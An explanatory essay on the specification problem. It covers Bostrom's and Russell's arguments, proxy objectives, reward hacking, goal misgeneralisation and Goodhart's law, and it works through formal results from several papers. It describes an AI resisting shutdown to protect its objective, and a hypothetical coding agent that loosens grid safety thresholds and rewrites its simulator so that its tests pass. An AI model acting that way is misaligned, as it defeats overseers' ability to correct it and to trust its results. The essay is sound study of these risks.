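# The specification problem: why optimising a proxy objective goes wrong, and whether AI without goals avoids it

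## What Bostrom and Russell argue, and the terms needed to follow it

The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective so that a machine that maximises it does what people intended. An objective here is whatever designers build or train a system to maximise, written as a score over outcomes or behaviour. Engineers have long dealt with versions of this problem, and Bostrom and Russell each wrote a book arguing that it matters for the future of humanity.

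Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considered in *Superintelligence* (2014) what would happen if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence. Until then, as Miles Brundage noted in a review of the book, the subject had been discussed mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley who wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig, gave a similar warning in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019).

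Neither author numbers the steps, but the argument they share comes down to four premises:

1. People build capable machines to optimise objectives.
2. The objectives people can write down or measure are proxies. They stand in for what people want and rarely match it exactly.
3. Strong optimisation separates a proxy from the intention behind it. The more options a system compares, the likelier it is to find one that scores well and serves nobody.
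4. A capable system with a fixed objective resists correction, because a shutdown or a change of objective would lower its score.

The conclusion is that such a machine will harm people unless its designers get the objective right before they switch it on.

Premise 2 is harmless on its own. Every school exam is a proxy, for example, and most schools still function. To illustrate why goals are hard to specify, Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language has a term for happiness, and defining it in other human words does not help, because the definition must eventually be written in mathematical operators and memory addresses. This example assumes that programmers write goals by hand. Language models can now use the word "happiness" correctly, but a system can do that without having happiness as its objective.

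Premise 3 introduces the harm. Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" means satisfying a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a system asked to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. According to a commentary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks the obvious fix, a rule against interfering directly with facial muscles, would fail too. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 12* explains, the system can know what the programmers meant and still behave this way, because its goal is to produce smiles.

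Premise 4 explains why a faulty objective would be catastrophic. Engineers routinely ship faulty objectives and fix them later, but Bostrom expects "only one chance" with a superintelligence, because an unfriendly one would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Bostrom gave the reasoning two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still exists later and still has those goals, so survival and goal preservation are instrumental goals, useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists several exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals so that potential partners can trust its promises. Russell makes the same point about survival with a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once someone has switched it off.

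### A taxi ride in the field's vocabulary

An agent is anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and people. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the word does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. One of his examples is a self-driving taxi on its way to the airport. The taxi receives images from eight cameras thirty times a second and sends signals to the steering, brakes and accelerator twenty times a second. Its policy is the rule that determines which signals it sends in every situation it could meet.

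A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Suppose the designers deduct 1 point for every minute on the road and add 100 points on arrival. The return is the total over the whole trip, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. If γ is 0.99 per minute, a 100-point bonus for arriving in half an hour counts for about 74 points now. If γ is 1, the formula just adds up the rewards, which is good enough for a short drive.

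The taxi's return is uncertain because traffic varies, so the taxi can only maximise the expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which designers supply a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

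The taxi now has a choice of two routes. The motorway takes 30 minutes if it is clear, but one time in five there is a jam and the trip takes 80. The back roads always take 45. With γ at 1, the motorway returns 70 points on a clear day and 20 in a jam, so its expected return is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60. The back roads return 55, so the taxi takes the motorway.

Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is for the person concerned. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli introduced the idea because expected winnings alone did not explain people's choices. In Russell's example, most people prefer a certain $10 million to a 1 per cent chance of slightly over $1 billion, although the gamble is worth slightly more on average. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A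 to B and B to C, the agent can be described as maximising expected utility.

If the passenger's utility is 1 for catching the flight and 0 for missing it, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.8 and the back roads have 1, so the back-road route now ranks higher. Time on the road was a seemingly sensible proxy for what the passenger wanted, but minimising it on this trip leads to the wrong route.

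The passenger's score is also too simple. Russell points out that maximising the probability of catching a flight might mean leaving days early with an armed escort. Somebody has to weigh catching the flight against the passenger's time, money and dignity. Writing utility as a sum of rewards over time adds another constraint, because it relies on an assumption called stationarity: if two futures begin with the same event, a preference between them stays the same once that event has passed. Russell notes that rational agents need not satisfy this assumption, and that it rules out preferences that change over time.

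A system is goal-directed if it chooses outputs for the outcomes it expects them to produce. A route planner that simulates both roads and picks one is goal-directed. An emergency brake that fires whenever a shape looms in the camera serves a purpose but is not goal-directed. Russell calls such systems reflex agents and compares them to the human blink, which protects the eye without representing that aim. Expected utility only describes a system from the outside and can fit the planner and the brake equally well, so a system can behave as if it maximised something without containing any goal. Premise 4 therefore does not apply to the brake.

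### The standard model

Russell's diagnosis starts from the definition that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. But machines have no objectives of their own, so people set the objective and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this arrangement the standard model.

Optimising a specified objective is common well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise cost functions for jumbo jets and insulin pumps, statisticians minimise expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise utility or profit. The terms overlap so much that Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists utility, objective, loss and reward functions as equivalents, and calls them a central tool in most current machine learning systems. This is good evidence for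 premise 1 as a description of how engineers work, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the systems they build.

Russell argues that the definition suits people but not machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but a machine that is excellent at achieving *its* objectives is useful only if they happen to be the right ones, and nothing in the definition ensures that. This is why he claims in *Human Compatible* that the danger is succeeding too well. He would instead call a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions achieve *our* objectives, which leads to machines that are uncertain what those objectives are.

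Russell sees "very little chance" of specifying objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. This is a judgement about people and the real world, not a theorem. He accepts that the standard model works when people can state everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. For example, the rules of Go define winning, so a Go program can safely have winning as its objective.

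### Midas and Wiener

Russell calls this the King Midas problem. In the Greek myth, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, so his food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he starved.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave the story its modern form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then, a checkers-playing machine could learn to beat its programmer with ten to twenty hours of practice. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A proxy is an imitation of this kind.

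Russell shortens this sentence when he quotes it and leaves out Wiener's reason why people cannot interfere, which is that the machine acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it finishes. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory resists him. Wiener did remark that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, but he did not derive resistance from the objective itself, as Bostrom and Russell do. Premise 4 is therefore the newest part of the argument and the part the old stories support least.

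Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he wrote that automation would carry out requests literally, as magic does in folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Wiener warned that "a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to. He also wrote that poorly stated purposes had done little damage until then because people had lacked the technical power to carry them out fully.

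The same book contains an early example of someone knowingly designing a proxy. A good translation gives its readers the same impression that the original gave its own readers, which is hard to measure. So Wiener suggested having one machine translate English into Danish and a second translate the Danish back, then comparing the result with the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines could pass it with Danish that no Dane would understand, as long as the second could decode the first's output. Wiener preferred to keep an expert human translator in the system as its critic.

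### Where the two authors differ

Bostrom starts from a superintelligence with a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, and works out what follows. He argues that the danger comes from a wrong goal combined with overwhelming power. He separately defends, at length, the thesis that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. His remedy is to solve the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence does, before one exists. In his book's preface, he writes that many of its points "are probably wrong".

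Russell starts from the claim that the field of AI defines success wrongly. He argues that this mistake already does serious harm in fairly unintelligent systems if they reach enough people. His example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks. It learns to make billions of users more predictable, often by making their views more extreme. Russell treats this as an early example of what more capable machines would do with a wrong objective.

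The two versions therefore depend on different evidence. Bostrom's scenario is much weaker if no machine ever gains a decisive advantage over humanity, but Russell's complaint would still apply to any optimiser with real influence. Russell's version is more vulnerable if premise 1 is false. If engineers can build capable systems without giving them a fixed objective, his diagnosis does not apply to those systems, though they may carry other risks.

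### Three things that readers confuse

Both books speak of "the objective" of a machine. For a system that learns its behaviour, the phrase can mean any of these:

- The intended objective is what designers or users want. The passenger wants to reach the gate on time, unhurt and without a week's wait in the terminal. Perhaps nobody can write all of it down.
- The training reward is the number that the designers' program computes while the system learns, here minus 1 per minute and plus 100 on arrival.
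- The learned goal, if there is one, is whatever the trained system steers towards once it is on the road. Nobody wrote it, and nobody can simply read it off the reward.

A reward can fail to capture what its designer intended. If the program gives the bonus at every arrival, a taxi can collect it repeatedly by circling the terminal. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the intended objective. A system can also learn a different goal from the one the reward was meant to teach. Suppose the taxi trains in a city where the airport is the only place with parked aircraft. It might learn to head for parked aircraft, earn the full reward, and then deliver passengers in another city to an aviation museum. This is goal misgeneralisation, and a better-written reward might not have prevented it, because the right goal and the wrong one earned the same score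 during training.

Russell draws a parallel with the brain's reward system, which steers animals towards food and sex. This usually helps them pass on their genes, but people also take drugs and play video games for eighteen hours a day. On an island off Panama, a species of pygmy sloth appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in mangrove leaves and may be dying out. The parallel is loose because evolution has no intentions, but it shows that behaviour can bring a reward without the outcome the reward usually tracks.

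*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws a related distinction for machines, between an agent that maximises its reward signal, and so might seize control of the signal, and one whose utility function assigns value to states of the world. The two would behave very differently, although people might describe both as having "the same objective".

Russell writes of fixed objectives that "we ourselves have inserted". That fits a program like AlphaGo, which contains a hand-written routine for deciding whether a position is won or lost. It fits a trained network less well, because the designers insert the reward into the training process, and what ends up in the network is an empirical question. The problem in premise 3 can arise either way, since the training process is itself an optimiser that searches for high scores. Premise 4 applies only if training produces a goal-directed system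 whose goal would be frustrated by its own shutdown, because only such a system has an instrumental reason to resist correction.

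## What maximising does to things the objective leaves out

A proxy that correctly measures some of the things people care about can still go wrong because it omits others. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a strong optimiser controls n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell made the point on Edge.org, in a discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014).

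Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) also uses a drive to the airport. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get there as fast as possible. The car takes this literally and drives at 180 miles per hour, and the passenger goes to prison. If the passenger adds a rule to obey the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic, and perhaps pushes other cars aside at the terminal. Each new rule limits one variable but leaves another free to go to an extreme. In another example from the book, a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible induces tumours in every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

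Both stories are imaginary, and Russell's "often" leaves open when the claim holds.

### Why an unscored good runs out

A system that maximises an objective can usually score a little higher by taking resources from things the objective leaves out, because most things people value draw on the same land, money, time or energy. Without this scarcity, leaving a variable out of the objective would not by itself push it in any direction.

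Suppose thirty units of resources go to three goods, a, b and c, which could be food, housing and medicine. People's true utility is

U = ln a + ln b + ln c

and the proxy omits c:

P = ln a + ln b

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit of a good matter less than the one before. It also makes utility fall without limit as any good runs out. Whatever the amount of c, the proxy is highest when a and b split the remainder equally, which gives these results:

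| c | a and b, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 14.995 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

Removing the first unit of medicine raises the proxy by 0.10 and lowers true utility by less than 0.01. Going from c = 1 to c = 0.01 raises the proxy by only about 0.07 but lowers true utility by 4.5 points. An optimiser that stops when the gains become small would not take that last step, but one that fully maximises the proxy would, because the step raises the proxy from 5.35 to 5.42 and the proxy doesn't penalise the lost utility.

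Maximising the proxy can raise true utility at first. If the starting point is 5 units each of a and b and 20 of c, true utility is 6.21. Maximising the proxy moves resources out of c, which is what people would want, and true utility rises to 6.91 by the time c has fallen to 10. After that it falls, and once c drops below about 2.7 people are worse off than when they started. Anyone who stopped testing before c fell below 10 would conclude that the proxy worked.

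None of this happens if the goods do not compete. If medicine has its own budget of 10 units that cannot be used for anything else, the optimiser gains nothing by cutting it. Medicine is also partly protected if it helps to produce food, because sick farmers grow less. The optimiser will then keep as much medicine as farming requires, which may be less than people want.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that Russell's claim is probably true when maximising pushes the scored variables to unusual values, but less obviously true when they only have to reach plausible ones. The table partly supports this. A system that needs a proxy score of 5.05 can get it with 5 units of medicine left, which lowers true utility by 0.25. But leaving 0.01 units also meets the target, and a system that only has to meet the target has no reason to prefer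 one outcome over the other.

According to *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a system is likely to push variables to extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. Real systems don't, and uncertainty is a reason to keep reserves. A system would therefore keep some medicine if it suspects it may need it later to produce food or housing. But if it is confident that medicine contributes to neither, uncertainty about next year's harvest gives it no reason to keep any.

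### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the conditions under which an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm. In their model, a person can change the world only through a robot, and makes these assumptions about it:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes. People want more of each, so true utility strictly increases in every attribute.
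- A constraint limits which states are possible. More of any attribute uses up some of the available room, so all the attributes compete.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The proxy strictly increases in each of these.
- The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

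Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. They found the same eventual loss of utility with every other pair of attributes in the proxy.

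"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a robot maximising a proxy settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This need not be a disaster, since some attributes are acceptable at their minimum.

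Their main theorem gives the condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. For any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually takes true utility to that level or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or leaves it worse than u.

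The table above shows how the proof works. Among the acceptable states, meaning the splits that give people at least u = 0.81, the highest proxy score is about 5.42, at c = 0.01. Compactness guarantees that such a maximum exists. But the robot can raise the proxy further by moving a little more from c to a. The highest proxy scores therefore lie outside the acceptable states, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually leave them. The same argument applies at every other value of u, and a different search algorithm would not help.

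Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, then some incomplete proxy can be pushed as high as possible along a path on which true utility keeps returning to at least u. The theorem therefore does not show that every proxy fails in every world. But it covers many ordinary worlds, because diminishing returns and rising costs, with some technical conditions, are enough to make the set compact.

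The argument is weakest in what it assumes about utility when a good reaches its floor. Suppose utility is the sum of the square roots of the three goods instead of their logarithms. The optimiser still removes all the medicine, but utility falls only from 9.49 to 7.75, a loss of 18 per cent. The recommender example's formula, taken literally, also produces a mild loss. The system stops at zero diversity because a negative value would have a larger square and use up room under the constraint. Utility ends at about 14.1 out of a possible 20.

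How far an attribute can fall depends on what the machine can affect as well as on what people value. Lanier argued in the Edge essay that the danger lies in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, whatever algorithm controls it. A program that can only choose films, for example, has few ways to affect the food supply. This is a fair reason to worry less about many narrow systems, but it offers little reassurance about systems with broad access to money, infrastructure or people.

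### Two ways to get the gains back

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything that its proxy leaves out. In the three-good example, suppose a, b and c start at 4, 16 and 10. With c held at 10, the robot can only move resources between a and b, so it moves both to 10 and utility rises from 6.46 to 6.91. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the proxy equals true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people.

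A robot should leave many things alone, but nobody can write the full list. A blanket rule against changing the world might protect them, but it would also block useful changes. For example, a robot that starts from the 5, 5 and 20 split and must leave c alone cannot improve anything.

The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee any benefit, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it wastes nothing and takes from omitted attributes only to increase the ones in its proxy.

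The person then needs to know which attributes currently matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the room that the increase uses up. For the three goods, this is 1 divided by the amount of the good, so amounts of 5, 5 and 20 give sensitivities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, weighted as people weight them, an efficient robot's small gains on the proxy also raise utility. The person keeps rechecking the sensitivities and updating the proxy, and in this example stops when all three goods reach 10.

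When the person can do both, and the robot trades between the most and least sensitive attributes while holding the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. This result also assumes that utility has diminishing returns and that the constraint is well behaved.

This works only if both the robot and the people behave unusually well. The robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not hinder them from changing its proxy. Premise 4 gives reason to doubt the second condition. People must also notice that medicine is running out and know how much that matters, even though the problem began because the objective left medicine out. The approach is still an improvement, because noticing a shortage is usually easier than foreseeing it.

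### Does a longer objective help?

Adding c to the proxy solves the three-good problem completely, but designers may add many terms and still miss something. Suppose 1,000 units go to a hundred goods, 10 units each, and the proxy covers ninety-nine. The optimiser will move the last good's share to the others, however small the gain. With logarithmic utility, the move raises the proxy by only about 1 point in total, while the loss in true utility has no limit. With square roots, the loss is half a per cent. A nearly complete objective is therefore nearly good enough if people can live without the omitted good, but otherwise it may be no better than a crude one.

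Russell thinks that adding terms to the objective eventually works for driving. With enough of them, the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Driving has only local effects, and engineers can find most of the missing terms by trial and error in simulators, in millions of miles of supervised testing, and finally on the road. Russell worries that we could not test a superintelligent system with global effects in a simulator, or try again if it went wrong.

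In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much designers would have to specify in advance. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch an objective after seeing it fail, but they are concerned about how many failures remain to be found.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Someone could add a rule against either trick, but only after thinking of it.

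The argument covers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brings them about. It does not apply to training a system to imitate human actions. Scoring outcomes is appealing because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result from behaviour chosen with no information about the world or about what people want. A humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
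- The primordial value is the best expected result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

They suppose that the primordial value is close to zero, the contemporary value is well above it, and a safety threshold V† lies between them. Performance below the threshold counts as catastrophic, even if humans survive. Someone who sets the threshold high could therefore call a fairly modest loss catastrophic.

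To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

Here ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. In this case the distributions are two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. When ε is tiny, D is roughly V† × log₂(1/ε), which grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The term p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, which is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face.

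A toy case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose outcomes fall into a thousand equally likely groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, so p is one in a thousand. The designer writes the proxy before anyone knows which group that is, so the proxy has to single out a safe outcome in every group. This takes about a thousand times as much information as singling out one safe outcome.

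The bound depends heavily on its inputs. If V† is 0.5, ε is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the formula requires about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes for the grid agent because they suppose that specifying a single safe outcome could take terabytes. The formula gives such a figure only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

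That is less absurd than it may sound, because an outcome here is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, and nearly every possible record is gibberish. The more doubtful assumption is that each outcome's true reward is independent of every other's. If that were so, you could infer nothing about the next blackout from knowing that one was bad, and no short rule could separate the good outcomes from the bad. The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable. But people mostly want things fairly close to the lives they already have, which gives a capable system many clues about what they want.

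Marklund and colleagues address the first problem with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. Rewards are identical within a cell and independent between cells, and p becomes the attainability of a whole cell. They argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems right for narrow cells but wrong for a broad one such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", which an agent could bring about in countless ways in almost any environment, so that 1/p would be close to 1. Their result is therefore much more worrying if human preferences vary irregularly across many narrow cells than if a few broad rules capture most of what matters, and we can't tell from the theorem which is true.

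### Stopping in time

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from a default mix of uninformed policies, and use a number λ (lambda) for optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the default, and as λ grows it optimises the proxy harder. They prove that for any information budget above zero, optimising some proxy within the budget at some positive λ does better than the contemporary value. The only substantive condition is that some default policies have a chance of being better than others.

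The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. Because the noise is unrelated to what people want, a slight shift towards policies with higher proxy scores is, on average, a slight shift towards better ones. The theorem shows that a helpful combination exists, but it does not establish how large the improvement is or whether an engineer's actual proxy would produce one.

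Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, often by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its pretrained version or by stopping training early. They then usually deploy the model with frozen parameters, so it is not explicitly maximising the training objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when these frozen systems are safe.

Stopping in time also requires knowing when to stop. In the three-good example that begins with 20 units of medicine, the right time is when 10 are left. The proxy is then at 4.61 and still rising smoothly, so only someone who is also tracking the medicine could know that the time has come.

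## What maximising does when the proxy contains errors

A proxy can also fail even when it leaves nothing out. An exam may cover the whole syllabus and still misjudge some pupils, if one guesses luckily or another has a headache. These errors hardly affect the class average, but they matter much more to someone picking the pupil with the highest mark, because good luck helps a pupil come top.

The general observation is called Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary economics, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, note that most people know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues,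 2022) includes the example of universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

Goodhart's law is vague. Many measures still work fairly well after they become targets. Whether a measure fails, and how badly, depends largely on what kind of errors it contains.

### The best of a thousand

Write each candidate's proxy score as its true value plus an error:

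U = V + X

Suppose a system draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The candidates could be job applicants, plans or a language model's draft answers. Suppose also that V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average. U has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and the winner's expected proxy score is √2 × 3.24, or about 4.6. V and X enter the sum in the same way, so on average half of this score, about 2.3, is true value and the other half is error.

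If the variances differ, true value makes up a share Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) of the expected score, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With an error variance of 9, for example, the winner would score about 10 and be worth about 1.

The winner in the original example is worth less than its proxy score, but choosing it was still a good idea. A random candidate is worth 0 on average, and choosing by true value would have yielded only 3.24. Searching harder also keeps improving the result. Errors like these make the proxy overstate the gains but do no other harm.

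### Errors with heavy tails

Normal errors are very rarely huge. The chance of one above 6 is about one in a billion. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, and financial returns are a standard example. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, while the true values stay as they were. An error above 6 now has a chance of one in 36. This changes the winner's expected true value a great deal:

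| Candidates | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is usually above 30, but the largest true value is only about 3. The candidate with the highest proxy score is therefore almost always the one with the largest error. Since the errors are independent of the true values, this candidate is about as good as one picked at random. Choosing the best-scoring of a few candidates does improve the true value, but searching through many more undoes the gain.

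Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the required proxy score eventually returns the expected true value to what it was with no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error is independent and has very light tails, the expected true value grows without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit.

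If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy can't do worse on average than not selecting, because a higher true value only makes a candidate more likely to pass any threshold. Selection can do worse only if the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have thicker tails where the true value is lower. The highest scores then come mostly from very bad candidates with very large errors, and as selection becomes stricter, the expected true value eventually falls without limit.

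Optimising a proxy can also fail with light-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre candidates, whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for everyone else. To score 10, an accurately measured candidate must have a true value of 10, ten standard deviations above average. A mediocre candidate needs an error of about 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is far more likely, so nearly all the top scorers are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues state that their average true value approaches 0 as the score increases. The limit should be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case the gain in true value is limited.

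Feedback between a system and its users might produce this kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommender whose users become addicted to whatever it shows them, and scored 100,000 versions of it with a measure that underestimates the addiction. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied users most. They treat this as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommenders.

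### Benign, weak and strong Goodhart

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, sort these outcomes into three regimes, which depend mainly on how thick the tail of the error is compared with the tail of the true value:

- Under benign Goodhart, optimising the proxy keeps improving the true value, even if the score becomes less informative about which of the top candidates is better. The normal example behaves this way.
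- Under weak Goodhart, the true value stops improving. More optimisation is useless but harmless.
- Under strong Goodhart, the true value falls as the proxy rises, in the worst cases without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example of the weak kind in which true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. If the error averages 0.1, selection lifts the average true value from 0.5 to about 0.9, where it stays however high the threshold goes. If the error is very small but follows a power law, the average rises close to 1 and then drops back to 0.5 as the threshold rises.

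Papers define the strong and weak forms of Goodhart's law differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reserve "strong" for cases in which the true value goes to its minimum, so they count a return to the baseline as weak. They also found a case with dependent errors in which a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so tail thickness alone does not determine the outcome.

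Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves free. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or work out in advance where the breaking point is. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang seem right about the point at which selecting on a proxy starts to backfire. They studied two proxies that each have a correlation above 0.9999 with the goal. In one setting, selection starts to backfire at roughly the best 1 candidate in 256, and in the other only at about 1 in 4 million. For the setting where it backfires sooner, their rule of thumb is that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 14 per cent, and that selecting the top 1 per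 cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing how thick a tail is doesn't show that it is thick. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The larger model's scores for answers from an ordinary chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text also found nothing extreme. The best string it found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would change the chat model's behaviour enormously and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is mildly reassuring about tails, but Kwa and colleagues' favourable result for light tails assumes that errors don't depend on true value, and they expect that real errors do.

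### Hackable proxies

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard anyone optimises it. Skalse and colleagues give this hope an exact form. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and unhackable otherwise.

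Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

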